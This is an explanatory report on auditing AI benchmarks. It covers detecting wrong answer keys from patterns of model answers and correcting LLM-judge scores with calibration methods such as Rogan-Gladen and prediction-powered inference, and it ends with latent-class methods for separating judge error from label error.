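Agreement was a weaker signal here than on MMLU. Where eight or more models had converged on one answer, the flag was upheld on 59 of 94 questions (63%). It was also upheld on six of the 13 questions that all twelve models had missed without converging. This may be partly because eight votes out of twelve is a looser test than unanimity. Some of the twelve were also small models, which are more likely to choose the same plausible wrong answer.

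No clinician reviewed the flags, so nobody knows how many of the 125 are correct. The auditor and the defender may have learned the same mistakes as the twelve models, and a defender that makes the same mistake will reject a correct key. This defender upheld only 11 of 136 keys, or 8%. In Ye and colleagues' audit of MedCalc-Bench, physicians sided with the original label in a fifth of the disputes they settled. If a fifth of these 125 flags were also wrong, 100 would be correct.

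The clean result on the controls is less reassuring than it looks, because every model had answered those questions correctly, so they were the ones an auditor was least likely to get wrong. A better control group would be hard questions whose keys clinicians had confirmed. Adding some deliberately false keys would show how many errors the auditor misses.

Clinicians would also need to decide what kind of fault each flag describes. In 100 of the 125 flags, the auditor described the question as ambiguous or flawed, or another answer as equally defensible. A physician might accept the auditor's facts and still consider the key's answer better for the patient.

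The same model produced doubtful findings in another field. In November 2026, a widely shared post reported 872 "major errors" that Claude Opus 5.5 had identified in astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) reports that the astrophysicist Paul Torrey examined a few of them in papers he knew. In one case, the model had flagged a statement that a set of simulations matched observations. Torrey thought the wording was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and so not an error. A few examples aren't enough to estimate an error rate, but they show how a model can report a question of emphasis as an error.

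Nananukul and Kejriwal have released the flagged questions, with both reviewers' reasons, for clinicians to check. The clinicians' conclusions would hardly affect the ranking of the models. Removing all 125 flagged questions raised every model's score by two to three points, and the only change in the order was that two tied models were no longer tied.

### Finding wrong keys from patterns of answers

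Requiring unanimity doesn't account for how good each model is, and it excludes every item on which one model gives a different answer. A vote among models can be less strict. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025) used an ensemble of models to flag labels in four datasets about whether a text is consistent with its source, and in a set of ratings of summaries. They found a substantial number of label errors, and correcting them significantly raised the models' measured performance.

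Other methods look for items on which models that do well on the rest of the benchmark are less likely to match the key than weak models are. On a sound item, the stronger models should be more likely to match it, so the key may be wrong.

The Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* project calculates three statistics for each benchmark item, including the correlation between success on that item and the score on the whole test. It flags items whose values fall outside the expected range, such as a negative correlation. Experts then reviewed the 50 most suspicious items in each of nine benchmarks. They confirmed that 84% of these items were faulty in one benchmark, and a smaller share in each of the others. The three statistics detected different faults, and none detected all of them. Some items were faulty because the question was ambiguous or the grading program had misread answers, so the 84%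 doesn't measure how precisely the method detects wrong keys.

The project also tried OpenAI's o1 as a first reviewer on 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 98% of the questions it called faulty were faulty. But about 28 of the roughly 30 faulty questions had grading problems, such as a program that rejected "$4.00" because the key had "4". Only one had a wrong key, so the result is almost no evidence of how well o1 detects wrong keys.

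Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use a more detailed model of the answers. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it estimates the ability of the people taking a test and the difficulty of its questions together. In the version they use, the probability that a model matches the key is

P = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The discrimination, a, is how sharply the item separates weak models from strong ones, and σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. The floor, c, is roughly the chance of matching the key by guessing. The ceiling, d, is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model matches the key. It is close to 1 for a sound item, even a hard one, and close to 0 for an item with a wrong key.

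Estimating the ceiling d directly proved unstable, so Land and Bikel fit the curve twice for each item, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0. They flagged the item if the second curve fit the answers better. Using answers from 114 models on about 19,000 items from seven benchmarks, they flagged 874 items. In one of these, the answer marked as preferred claimed that women are expected to lead business meetings in Japan.

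The published precision figures are hard to compare, because different people or models decided which keys were wrong:

| Signal | Confirmed faults | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve models unanimous against the MMLU key | 63 of 63 resolved, six open | MMLU-Redux reviewers, Yue and Vance |
| Stanford's statistics, top 50 items | up to 84%, counting all faults | Experts |
| Item response theory, top 200 items | 95%, leaving out subjective items | GPT-5.4 |
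| Item response theory, all 874 flagged items | 81%, counting subjective items as faults | GPT-5.4 |

The last two rows depend on GPT-5.4, which read other models' arguments for and against each key. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models on the panel, but precision in the top 100 stayed at 98% without it. It may still share mistakes with the other strong models, in which case it would accept their wrong answers and judge correct keys to be wrong. Land and Bikel reviewed the top flagged items themselves and found that GPT-5.4 caught many bad labels but sometimes defended a key on an item they would have called subjective.

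The method also misses many faulty items. About 3% of the items it did not flag were mislabelled or subjective, according to GPT-5.4. At that rate, the some 18,000 unflagged items include roughly 550 faulty ones, compared with about 710 among the flagged items. The method therefore found a little over half of the faulty items.

Using only the strongest models works almost as well as the full method. Ranking items by how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the key gave 91.5% precision in the top 200, compared with 95% for the full method and 73.5% for counting all 114 models equally. The full method loses its advantage with fewer models. Its precision in the top 100 fell from 98% with 114 models to 90% with 29 and 71% with seven, while plain disagreement with seven models reached 75%.

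Neither approach can distinguish a wrong key from a correct key on a question that misleads only strong models. On some questions, weak models guess and occasionally choose the right option, while strong models all follow the same plausible but false reasoning. This produces the same pattern of answers as a wrong key. The method flagged six of 165 questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Land and Bikel counted all six as false alarms because they assumed that the expert-written keys were right, so if some of those six keys are wrong, the method did better than its score indicates.

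Flagged items can also point to problems with the models under test. A reward model scores responses, often to train another model. Skywork-Reward V2, a leading reward model, matched 78% of the keys that the method considered wrong on human-preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have seen those labels in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmarks.

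## Correcting benchmark scores for judge error

Even with a perfect answer key, a judged score can be wrong, because the judge still misgrades some responses. If the benchmark's builders have a calibration set with human labels they trust, they can measure how often the judge errs in each direction and correct the score. The method comes from medicine, where an imperfect test gives a false picture of how many people have a disease. (If the human labels are themselves wrong, the correction inherits their errors.)

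### From the judged score to the true accuracy

Let θ be the share of responses that are truly correct, q₁ the judge's sensitivity and q₀ its specificity. The judge accepts correct responses at the rate q₁ and incorrect ones at the rate 1 − q₀, so the judged score is

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Collecting the terms in θ gives

p = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

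Rogan and Gladen published this estimate in 1978, and Lee and colleagues apply it to language-model judges. The hypothetical judge with 97.8% sensitivity and 30% specificity scored a model at 95% when its true accuracy was 90%. For that score, the estimate is (0.95 + 0.30 − 1) / (0.978 + 0.30 − 1), or 90%.

Statisticians call the denominator Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts correct and incorrect responses equally often. The expected gap between two models' judged scores is their true gap multiplied by J, so this judge, with a J of 0.28, would shrink a true ten-point gap to about 2.8 points.

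Judge errors make a benchmark score too high when few responses are correct, because wrongly accepted responses outnumber wrongly rejected ones, and too low when most are correct, because the reverse is true. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, which overstates any true accuracy below 75% and understates any above it.

### GPT-5 mini on TruthfulQA

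Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, used GPT-5 mini to mark answers for a study of how to detect false statements by language models. They checked the judge on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions and come with human-labelled answers:

| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini accepts | 897 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini rejects | 83 | 869 |
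| Total | 980 | 873 |

Sensitivity is 897/980, or 91.5%, and specificity is 869/873, or 99.5%. If GPT-5 mini accepts 80% of another model's responses and makes errors at the same rates, the estimated true accuracy is

(0.800 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.995 + 0.915 − 1) ≈ 0.87

The judge agreed with people on 95.3% of these answers, yet the correction is seven points. Nearly all its errors are in the same direction, so they don't cancel out.

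These rates apply only to the procedure that Fujikawa and Sato used. They started with 2,000 answers. Whenever GPT-5 mini rejected one, they had it check again from its own knowledge, and they dropped the answer if the second check found it factual, which removed 147 answers. If people had labelled all 147 correct, the judge's sensitivity without the second check would be 897/1,127, or 79.6%. The same judged score of 80% would then imply a true accuracy of 100.5%, which is impossible. Anyone who uses GPT-5 mini without the second check therefore needs to measure its error rates again.

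The rates may also change with the model being tested. The correct answers that GPT-5 mini rejected were typically hedged or incomplete, so its sensitivity will probably be lower for a model that hedges often.

A judge's error rates also differ between benchmarks. Fujikawa and Sato had Claude Sonnet 5.5 re-mark 3,600 responses that GPT-5 mini had marked, given by three models to questions from four other benchmarks. The two judges agreed on 99.7% of one model's answers to trivia questions but on only 88.0% of another's answers to biomedical questions, many of which ask for lists. On those biomedical questions, GPT-5 mini accepted 66% of the responses and Sonnet accepted 76%. Correcting the 66% with GPT-5 mini's error rates on TruthfulQA would raise it to 72%, still four points below Sonnet's figure.

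### How uncertain is a corrected score?

A corrected score is uncertain because the benchmark has a limited number of responses and because the judge's error rates are only estimates. Suppose the judge marks n responses, and the calibration set has m₁ correct and m₀ incorrect ones. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected score as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

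The first term comes from the benchmark, the second from the estimate of specificity and the third from the estimate of sensitivity. The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance. Lee and colleagues also make small adjustments that matter mainly for small samples.

If GPT-5 mini accepts 800 of 1,000 responses, the corrected score is 87.3%, with an interval from 84.1% to 90.5%. The usual interval around the raw score, 77.5% to 82.5%, does not include the corrected score. Judging more responses would narrow the corrected interval, but its margin would stay above 1.7 points either way because the calibration set stays the same size.

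Lee and colleagues tested their interval in simulations with a judge of 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, 1,000 judged responses and 200 calibration labels. Their interval contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time. The interval around the raw score almost never did, except where the judge's false positives and false negatives canceled out.

They also worked out how to divide a fixed number of calibration labels between correct and incorrect responses. When the judge is fairly accurate, the interval is narrowest if

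m₀/m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √((1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁))

So correct responses should get more of the labels when the judged score is high or when the judge mostly errs by rejecting correct responses. Both are true of GPT-5 mini in this example. For 200 labels and an unlimited number of judged responses, the variance formula gives these margins:

| Choice of calibration responses | Correct | Incorrect | 95% margin, in points |
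|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 100 | 100 | ±5.2 |
| Random sample of the model's responses | 175 | 25 | ±4.0 |
| Lee and colleagues' rule | 189 | 11 | ±3.8 |

The rule barely improves on a random sample here, and it leaves only 11 incorrect responses for checking specificity. A judge that wrongly accepts one incorrect response in ten would still reject all 11 about 31% of the time, and its specificity would then look perfect. Lee and colleagues recommend first estimating the error rates from a pilot set, for example ten correct and ten incorrect responses, before dividing the rest.

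Nobody knows which responses are correct before labelling them, so getting a chosen mix of correct and incorrect ones can take extra work. Builders could add deliberately wrong answers, but these may not resemble models' real mistakes.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another method corrects the score without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Prediction-powered inference starts with the judge's average over all the responses. People then label a random sample of the same responses, and the method adds the average difference between their labels and the judge's verdicts:

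estimate = judged score on the unlabelled responses + (human score − judged score) on the labelled sample

Suppose the judge accepts 80% of a model's 10,000 responses. People accept 174 of another 200 responses, while the judge accepts 160 of the same 200. The judge's acceptance rate is seven points too low on this sample, so the corrected estimate for the model is 87%.

A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge only as much weight as it deserves:

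estimate = human score on the sample + λ × (judged score on the unlabelled responses − judged score on the sample)

If the judge accepts 78% of the labelled sample but 80% of the rest, the sample was probably a little harder than the benchmark as a whole, so the estimate should go up. The weight λ determines by how much. Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels. The best weight for GPT-5 mini in this example is about 0.63, so the estimate would rise by 1.3 points.

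Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared the methods. They proved that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference is always at least as precise as the Rogan-Gladen estimate, and strictly more precise unless the judge is perfect. For correct-or-incorrect verdicts, PPI++ with the best weight reaches the lowest variance that any method of this general kind can achieve. Their formulas give these results for GPT-5 mini's error rates, a true accuracy of 87%, 200 randomly chosen human labels and an unlimited number of judged responses:

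| Method | 95% margin, in points | Human labels needed for the same margin without a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±4.6 | 200 |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±4.0 | about 270 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.6 | about 320 |
| PPI++ | ±3.0 | about 470 |

The differences are much larger for weak judges. In Chen and colleagues' simulations with a judge of 60% sensitivity and 60% specificity, Rogan-Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

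They also tried the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' responses. They estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rivals, with GPT-4o mini or GPT-5.2 as the judge. The methods used the human votes for a random tenth of the comparisons. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with the original method and 76 to 96 with Rogan-Gladen, which is so wide that it gives almost no information.

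But the judges don't seem to have helped even with PPI++. A tenth of the comparisons is 41 to 49 votes. By the usual formula, those votes alone would give a 90% interval 24 to 26 points wide, slightly narrower than the one from PPI++. The judges' J was between 0.14 and 0.46, so their verdicts contained little information about what people preferred.

The Rogan-Gladen estimate has an advantage when the calibration set comes from a different source than the responses being scored. Prediction-powered inference requires the calibration responses to be representative of those being scored. Lee and colleagues' judge, with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, would accept 60% of the responses from a model that is right half the time. If 75% of the responses in the calibration set are correct, the judge's errors on that set cancel out, so prediction-powered inference adds no correction and gives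 60%. If only 25% are correct, it subtracts 20 points and gives 40%. The Rogan-Gladen estimate is 50% in both cases, because it uses the calibration set only to estimate the judge's error rates, which are the same in the two sets.

A benchmark with human labels for a random sample of each model's responses should therefore use PPI++. If it has only an older calibration set, the Rogan-Gladen estimate is safer, provided the judge's error rates are the same on the new responses.

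Both methods extend to other kinds of score. For benchmarks with three grades, such as SimpleQA, Lee and colleagues replace sensitivity and specificity with a three-by-three table that shows, for each correct grade, how often the judge gives each of the three grades. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts prediction-powered inference to search results, where people label single documents but the score covers a whole list.

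### Sharing one calibration set among several models

Measuring the judge's error rates once and reusing them avoids the expense of labelling a separate sample for every model, but it works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on every model's responses.

Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly. The judge has a specificity of 90% for both, but its sensitivity is 95% for the first model and 85% for the second, which hedges more. It therefore scores them at 78% and 70%. If the benchmark's builders calibrate the judge on the first model's responses and apply those rates to both, the corrected scores are 80% and 71%. The correction widens a false gap of eight points to more than nine because it divides the difference by J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one), which is 0.85 here.

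Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much worse case on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions, and Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. Fiedler then estimated the difference with two judges. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead in points, with 95% intervals:

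| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

The raw scores put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction put it further ahead, with intervals that excluded the true value by a wide margin. Separate calibration removed the false certainty, but its intervals were too wide to use. Only PPI++ put the right model ahead, and it overstated the lead by about ten points. When a judge is this weak, PPI++ relies almost entirely on the human-labelled sample, which may have favoured Gemma by chance.

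This was foreseeable from the two judges' J values, which were 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's responses but only 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma's. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between models, with a confidence interval for that difference. If the interval excludes zero, the models shouldn't share a calibration set.

However, a shared correction can be misleading even when the interval for the difference in J includes zero. On mathematics questions, the intervals for both judges included zero, and the two models were only 0.3 points apart. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals for this gap excluded zero. PPI++ put Gemma less than one point behind. Small differences in the judge's error rates matter most when models are nearly equal, as leading models often are.

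Checking whether models can share a calibration set also requires labelled responses from each model, which uses up much of the expected saving. PPI++ does not avoid the problem either. Fiedler shows that when PPI++ has to use another model's calibration set, the weight that removes the bias is 1/J, which turns it into the Rogan-Gladen estimate.

If the cause of the difference is known, builders may be able to correct for it. Lee and colleagues suggest grouping responses by a feature that affects the judge, such as length, then correcting each group with its own error rates and averaging the results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) similarly lets the error rates vary between groups of responses. Grouping would help with the hedging model above if the judge treated hedged answers the same way whichever model wrote them, but each group needs its own labels.

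Replacing the judge changes the error rates as well. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared judges of different sizes and successive releases on four datasets. Among the Qwen3 judges, which ranged from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion brought a robust improvement. Successive releases of the MiniMax judges brought no robust improvement. Builders therefore can't assume that a newer judge is better, but to check, they only have to run it on the responses that people have already labelled.

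### How many human labels a judge can save

A team that can afford 1,000 human labels could do without a judge and have people mark 1,000 responses. Adding a judge is worthwhile only if it makes those labels go further. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that the possible gain depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the truth. With an unlimited number of judged responses, n human labels are worth at most

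n / (1 − ρ²)

labels without a judge. Their main result is that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it marks, this is never more than 2n. However many responses the judge marks, it can't replace more than half of the human labels.

Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right and a judge grades 90 of the 100 responses correctly. The judge is most useful here if all ten of its errors are rejections of right responses. It then rejects 20 responses, half of which are right. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the true labels is 0.44, so 1,000 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts give the same precision as 1,800 human labels alone.

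The limit applies to how accurately a judge marks responses, so a judge with an answer key has an advantage. Based on its TruthfulQA rates, GPT-5 mini would mark about 93% of responses correctly for a model with a true accuracy of 87%, which makes the judge more accurate than the model. The possible gain is then a factor of 2.3. For a model with a true accuracy of 95%, the judge would mark only 92% correctly, and the factor would fall to 1.5. A judge that has to work out the answers itself will reach the limit at a much lower model accuracy.

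Dorner and colleagues found that actual savings were usually smaller than the theory allows. On MMLU and MT-Bench, a set of open-ended requests, savings exceeded a factor of two only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones.

They also show why a high rate of agreement can't replace calibration. A judge that agrees with the truth on 95% of responses can overstate one model's score by five points and understate another's by five. Without further assumptions, its ranking is reliable only for models more than ten points apart. In one test, they used GPT-4's answers to MMLU, 84% of which were right, as the answer key. They then simulated a series of better models by correcting some of Claude Sonnet's wrong answers. Grading with GPT-4's key ranked these models in reverse order. Correcting a mistake that GPT-4 shared lowered a model's score, because the new answer no longer matched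 the key.

The Rogan-Gladen estimate needs an even better judge. By Lee and colleagues' calculations, if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for the judge to improve on human labels alone, even when the model being graded is right half the time. At 90%, the judge helps only if that model's true accuracy is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1 mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, another set of response comparisons, where judging is easier.

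More recent work has not removed the limit. Chen and colleagues prove that PPI++ already has the lowest possible variance, so better statistics can't extract much more from the same verdicts. A larger improvement would require a more accurate judge or other information about the responses. Asking the judge for a confidence score instead of a plain verdict may help a little, but Dorner and colleagues show that a slightly weaker form of the limit still applies.

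*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) examines how many human labels a study needs to reach a chosen precision when it also has a model's ratings. According to the paper, a model can acceptably replace people where the stakes are low and the thing being measured is well defined, but not in areas such as safety assessment or mental health, where expert judgement remains the standard.

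### What a benchmark report should state about its judge

Fiedler gives a checklist for reporting judged scores, and Yang and colleagues add several items. Together with the cases above, they suggest that a report should include:

- The judge's exact version and prompt, whether it saw the answer key, and any second check or fallback rule. A change in any of these can change the error rates.
- The raw score, the corrected score and the method of correction.
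- The four counts behind sensitivity and specificity, with confidence intervals for both rates and for J. A reader with the counts can redo the correction.
- Who labelled the calibration set, which model wrote the responses in it, and how many responses the builders dropped and why.
- A confidence interval that covers both the limited number of test responses and the uncertainty in the judge's error rates.
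- For comparisons, J for each model and the difference between them, and whether the models shared a calibration set.
- Separate results for subjects or types of question on which the judge may behave differently.

When J is low or differs between models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for the method with the most favourable result.

Anyone who reports the corrected score of 87.3% above should add that GPT-5 mini's error rates come from TruthfulQA and that nobody has measured them on this model or this benchmark. Until someone does, the interval doesn't account for how much the rates may differ here, which may be the largest source of error.

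## Telling judge error from label error when neither is trusted

Every correction for judge error so far has relied on correct human labels. When the labels also contain mistakes, a judge's agreement with them can be lower or higher than its true accuracy, and we can't tell which from the agreement alone.

### What a noisy key does to a judge's score

Suppose a benchmark has yes-or-no labels. The judge is right with probability a, the key is right with probability k, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

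A = ak + (1 − a)(1 − k)

If a judge is right 95% of the time and the answer key is right 90% of the time, they agree on 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86% of the items. A perfect judge would agree with the key on 90%. Anyone who treated the key as correct would report a 14% error rate for the first judge, almost three times its true rate of 5%.

A team that knows k can work backwards:

a = (A + k − 1) / (2k − 1)

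With A = 0.86 and k = 0.90, this gives 95%. The result would be 97% if k were 0.88 and 93% if k were 0.92, so the team needs a good estimate of k.

Medical researchers faced this problem decades ago. In *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, Hui and Walter (1980) give the example of computer diagnosis. Researchers who treat a physician's diagnosis as correct overestimate the computer's error rate.

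The formula fails when the judge and the key make the same mistakes. Take 1,000 items, with a key that is wrong on 100 of them:

| Judge | Mistakes on the 900 items with a right key | Mistakes on the 100 items with a wrong key | True accuracy | Agreement with the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 100% | 90% |
| Good, independent mistakes | 45 | 5 | 95% | 86% |
| Poor, shares all the key's mistakes | 100 | 100 | 80% | 90% |

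The poor judge makes four times as many mistakes as the good one, yet it agrees with the key more often than the good judge does and as often as the perfect judge. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found the same problem in simulated comparisons of two medical tests. The estimated difference in sensitivity or specificity was strongly biased only when one test shared its errors with the reference and the other did not. This can happen on a benchmark if a model related to one judge helped write the key, or if one judge's searches lead to the same misleading page that the key's author relied on.

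*The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* recommends that laboratories report "positive agreement" and "negative agreement" instead of sensitivity and specificity when the reference is imperfect.

### Reviewing only the disagreements

Many teams ask experts to re-examine the items on which the judge and the answer key disagree. When Huang and colleagues did this for SciFact, their estimate of DeepFact-Eval's accuracy rose from 84.6% to 94.7%. A similar review of Factcheck-Bench, a set of claims from model answers, raised the estimate from 82.0% to 93.0%.

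Both corrected figures assume that every agreement was right. On SciFact, DeepFact-Eval agreed with 159 of 188 labels, and the review credited it with 19 of the 29 disputes, for a total of 178 correct. If eight of the 159 agreements (5%) were shared mistakes, its accuracy would be 90.4%. If 19 of them (12%) were, its accuracy would be 84.6%, the same as before the review. On Factcheck-Bench, the annotators relabelled the disputed claims blind, which protects against a bias toward either side but cannot detect mistakes among the agreements.

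Medical statisticians call this procedure discrepancy analysis. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that it is typically not recommended because its estimates are biased. The bias is upward because every agreement already counts as a success and reviewing the disputes can only add more. Even a flawless review overstates the judge's accuracy by the share of items on which judge and key are both wrong. In the table, that share is half a point for the good judge and ten points for the poor one.

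The known-answer items in Huang and colleagues' experiment show how large the effect can be. The specialists and the first agent disagreed on 63 of the 143 items, and the agent was right on 40 of those. They gave the same verdict on the other 80, so a perfect review of only the disputes would have put the agent's accuracy at 120/143, or 84%. Its true accuracy was 73%, because 16 of the 80 agreements were wrong. Independent errors would have produced about 15 such items, so the shared errors came from both being wrong often rather than from a tendency to err together.

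Reviewing disagreements settles whether the judge or the answer key is more accurate. Where the two agree, they are right or wrong together, so the gap between their accuracies depends only on the items where they disagree. The review of SAFE's disagreements with the crowdworkers can therefore show that SAFE was more accurate, but not how often either was right. Similarly, when a team compares two judges, experts need to review only the items on which the judges differ.

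A team can also publish a review's findings without changing the headline figure. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, which tested a kit for detecting joint infections, investigated the discordant samples and reported the results but did not recalculate the kit's performance.

### Verifying the Verifiers

Searches for label errors can also miss flawed questions when the models agree with the answer key. Vendrow and colleagues describe their error counts as a lower bound because every model might read an ambiguous question the same way the answer key does.

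Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for bad labels in 1,749 items from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. Each item pairs a statement with a document, and the label records whether the document supports the statement. Four models gave verdicts with reasons, and on about 40% of the items at least one verdict contradicted the label. Model judges then screened the reasons for gaps and faulty logic, which left 344 items for people to inspect. Two annotators from the research team examined each one:

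| Finding | Items | Share of all 1,749 |
|---|---|---|
| The label was wrong | 117 | 6.7% |
| The item was ambiguous | 159 | 9.1% |
| The model was wrong | 68 | 3.9% |

The published counts imply that more than half of the 117 corrections changed "not supported" to "supported". Annotators may often have missed support that a model found. But the reviewers assessed the model's reasoning rather than labelling the items afresh, so a fluent argument could also have swayed them.

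Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous items raised nine models' scores by 8 to 13 points and changed their order. MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, fell from second to fifth. Part of that fall may come from how Seo and colleagues chose which items to review. The four models they used to find disputed labels were general-purpose models, like MiniCheck's rivals. If those four agreed with a wrong label, nobody reviewed it, and MiniCheck was marked wrong for giving the right answer. Seo and colleagues left the four models out of the ranking, but similar models could still benefit.

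They acknowledge that the 1,405 items they did not inspect may also contain errors. Their preliminary checks suggested that there were few.

### Reviewing agreements as well

A random sample of the agreements closes the gap. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 claims, and the judge and the key agree on 8,600 and disagree on 1,400. A review could go as follows:

1. The team draws 100 disagreements and 200 agreements at random.
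2. It shuffles them together and removes the label, the judge's verdict and reasons, and any sign of which group a claim came from.
3. Two experts label each claim separately, and a third settles any difference.
4. The team weights the results by each group's share of the benchmark.

The blinding matters for both groups because an expert who knows that a claim is in dispute will look harder for a fault, and one who knows that the judge and the key agree may barely check.

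Suppose the experts side with the judge on 60 of the 100 disagreements and find that judge and key were both wrong on ten of the 200 agreements. The estimates are

judge's accuracy = 0.14 × 0.60 + 0.86 × 0.95 = 90.1%

key's accuracy = 0.14 × 0.40 + 0.86 × 0.95 = 87.3%

Reviewing only the disagreements would have given the judge 94.4%. The standard error of the judge's figure is

√(0.14² × 0.60 × 0.40/100 + 0.86² × 0.95 × 0.05/200) ≈ 1.5 points

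so the 95% margin is about 2.9 points either way. Most of that uncertainty comes from the agreements, although they received twice as many reviews, because they make up 86% of the benchmark. The most precise way to divide 300 reviews here is about 80 disagreements and 220 agreements, nearly the opposite of what teams usually do. A token check of the agreements isn't enough either. If experts find no mistakes in 50 of them, the true rate could still be almost 6%, which would lower the judge's accuracy by five points.

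The design works only if the experts are much more accurate than the labels they are checking. If all 200 sampled agreements were right but the experts' final labels were wrong 5% of the time, the experts would still report ten shared mistakes, as many as in the example. Including items with known answers can show how often the experts make this error. On claims as hard as those in research reports, where specialists working alone were right 60.8% of the time, the results would mostly reflect the experts' own errors.

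### Estimating error rates without knowing the truth

If the experts also make mistakes, they count as one more fallible rater alongside the judge and the answer key. Latent-class models estimate the error rates of several fallible raters at once, treating each item's true label as an unknown (the "latent" class).

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed such a method for patient records. They applied it to five anaesthetists who had rated the same patients' fitness for surgery. The calculation goes in a loop:

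1. Guess the true label of each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and count how often each rater is wrong.
3. Use those error rates to work out the probability of each possible label for every item, giving more weight to the more accurate raters.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

We can tell judge error from label error without trusting either source because accurate raters agree with one another more than inaccurate ones do, provided their errors are independent given the true label.

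The data must also contain enough information. For yes-or-no labels, each rater has an unknown sensitivity and specificity, and the share of items whose true label is "yes" is unknown too. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, compare the number of unknowns with the number of independent proportions in the data:

| Raters | Unknowns | Independent proportions |
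|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |

A judge and a key are two raters. The data give only three independent numbers, which are the share of items that both accept, the share that only the judge accepts and the share that only the key accepts. These can't determine the five unknowns, which are the share of items that are true and each rater's error rates on true and on false items. For example, suppose half the items are true and each rater errs equally often on true and false items. An agreement rate of 86% then fits a judge that is right 95% of the time and a key that is right 90% of the time. It also fits the reverse, or a perfect judge and a key that is right 86% of the time.

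Hui and Walter found a way to manage with two raters, which is to use two populations with different shares of true cases. If each rater's error rates are the same in both, there are six unknowns (two sensitivities, two specificities and two shares) and six independent proportions. They compared two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the newer Tine, in a school district and a sanatorium:

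| Result | School district | Sanatorium |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 14 | 887 |
| Only Mantoux positive | 4 | 31 |
| Only Tine positive | 9 | 37 |
| Both negative | 528 | 367 |

Few people in the school district had tuberculosis, so the 9 of 537 people with a negative Mantoux who tested positive on the Tine test (1.7%) were probably false alarms. Most people in the sanatorium did have it, so the 31 of 918 people with a positive Mantoux who tested negative on the Tine test (3.4%) were probably missed cases. Hui and Walter's solution, which also allows for errors in the Mantoux test, gives the Tine test a false-alarm rate of 1.6% and a miss rate of 3.1%. The original sanatorium study put the miss rate at 3.3%, based on 362 patients whose tuberculosis was confirmed by laboratory culture.

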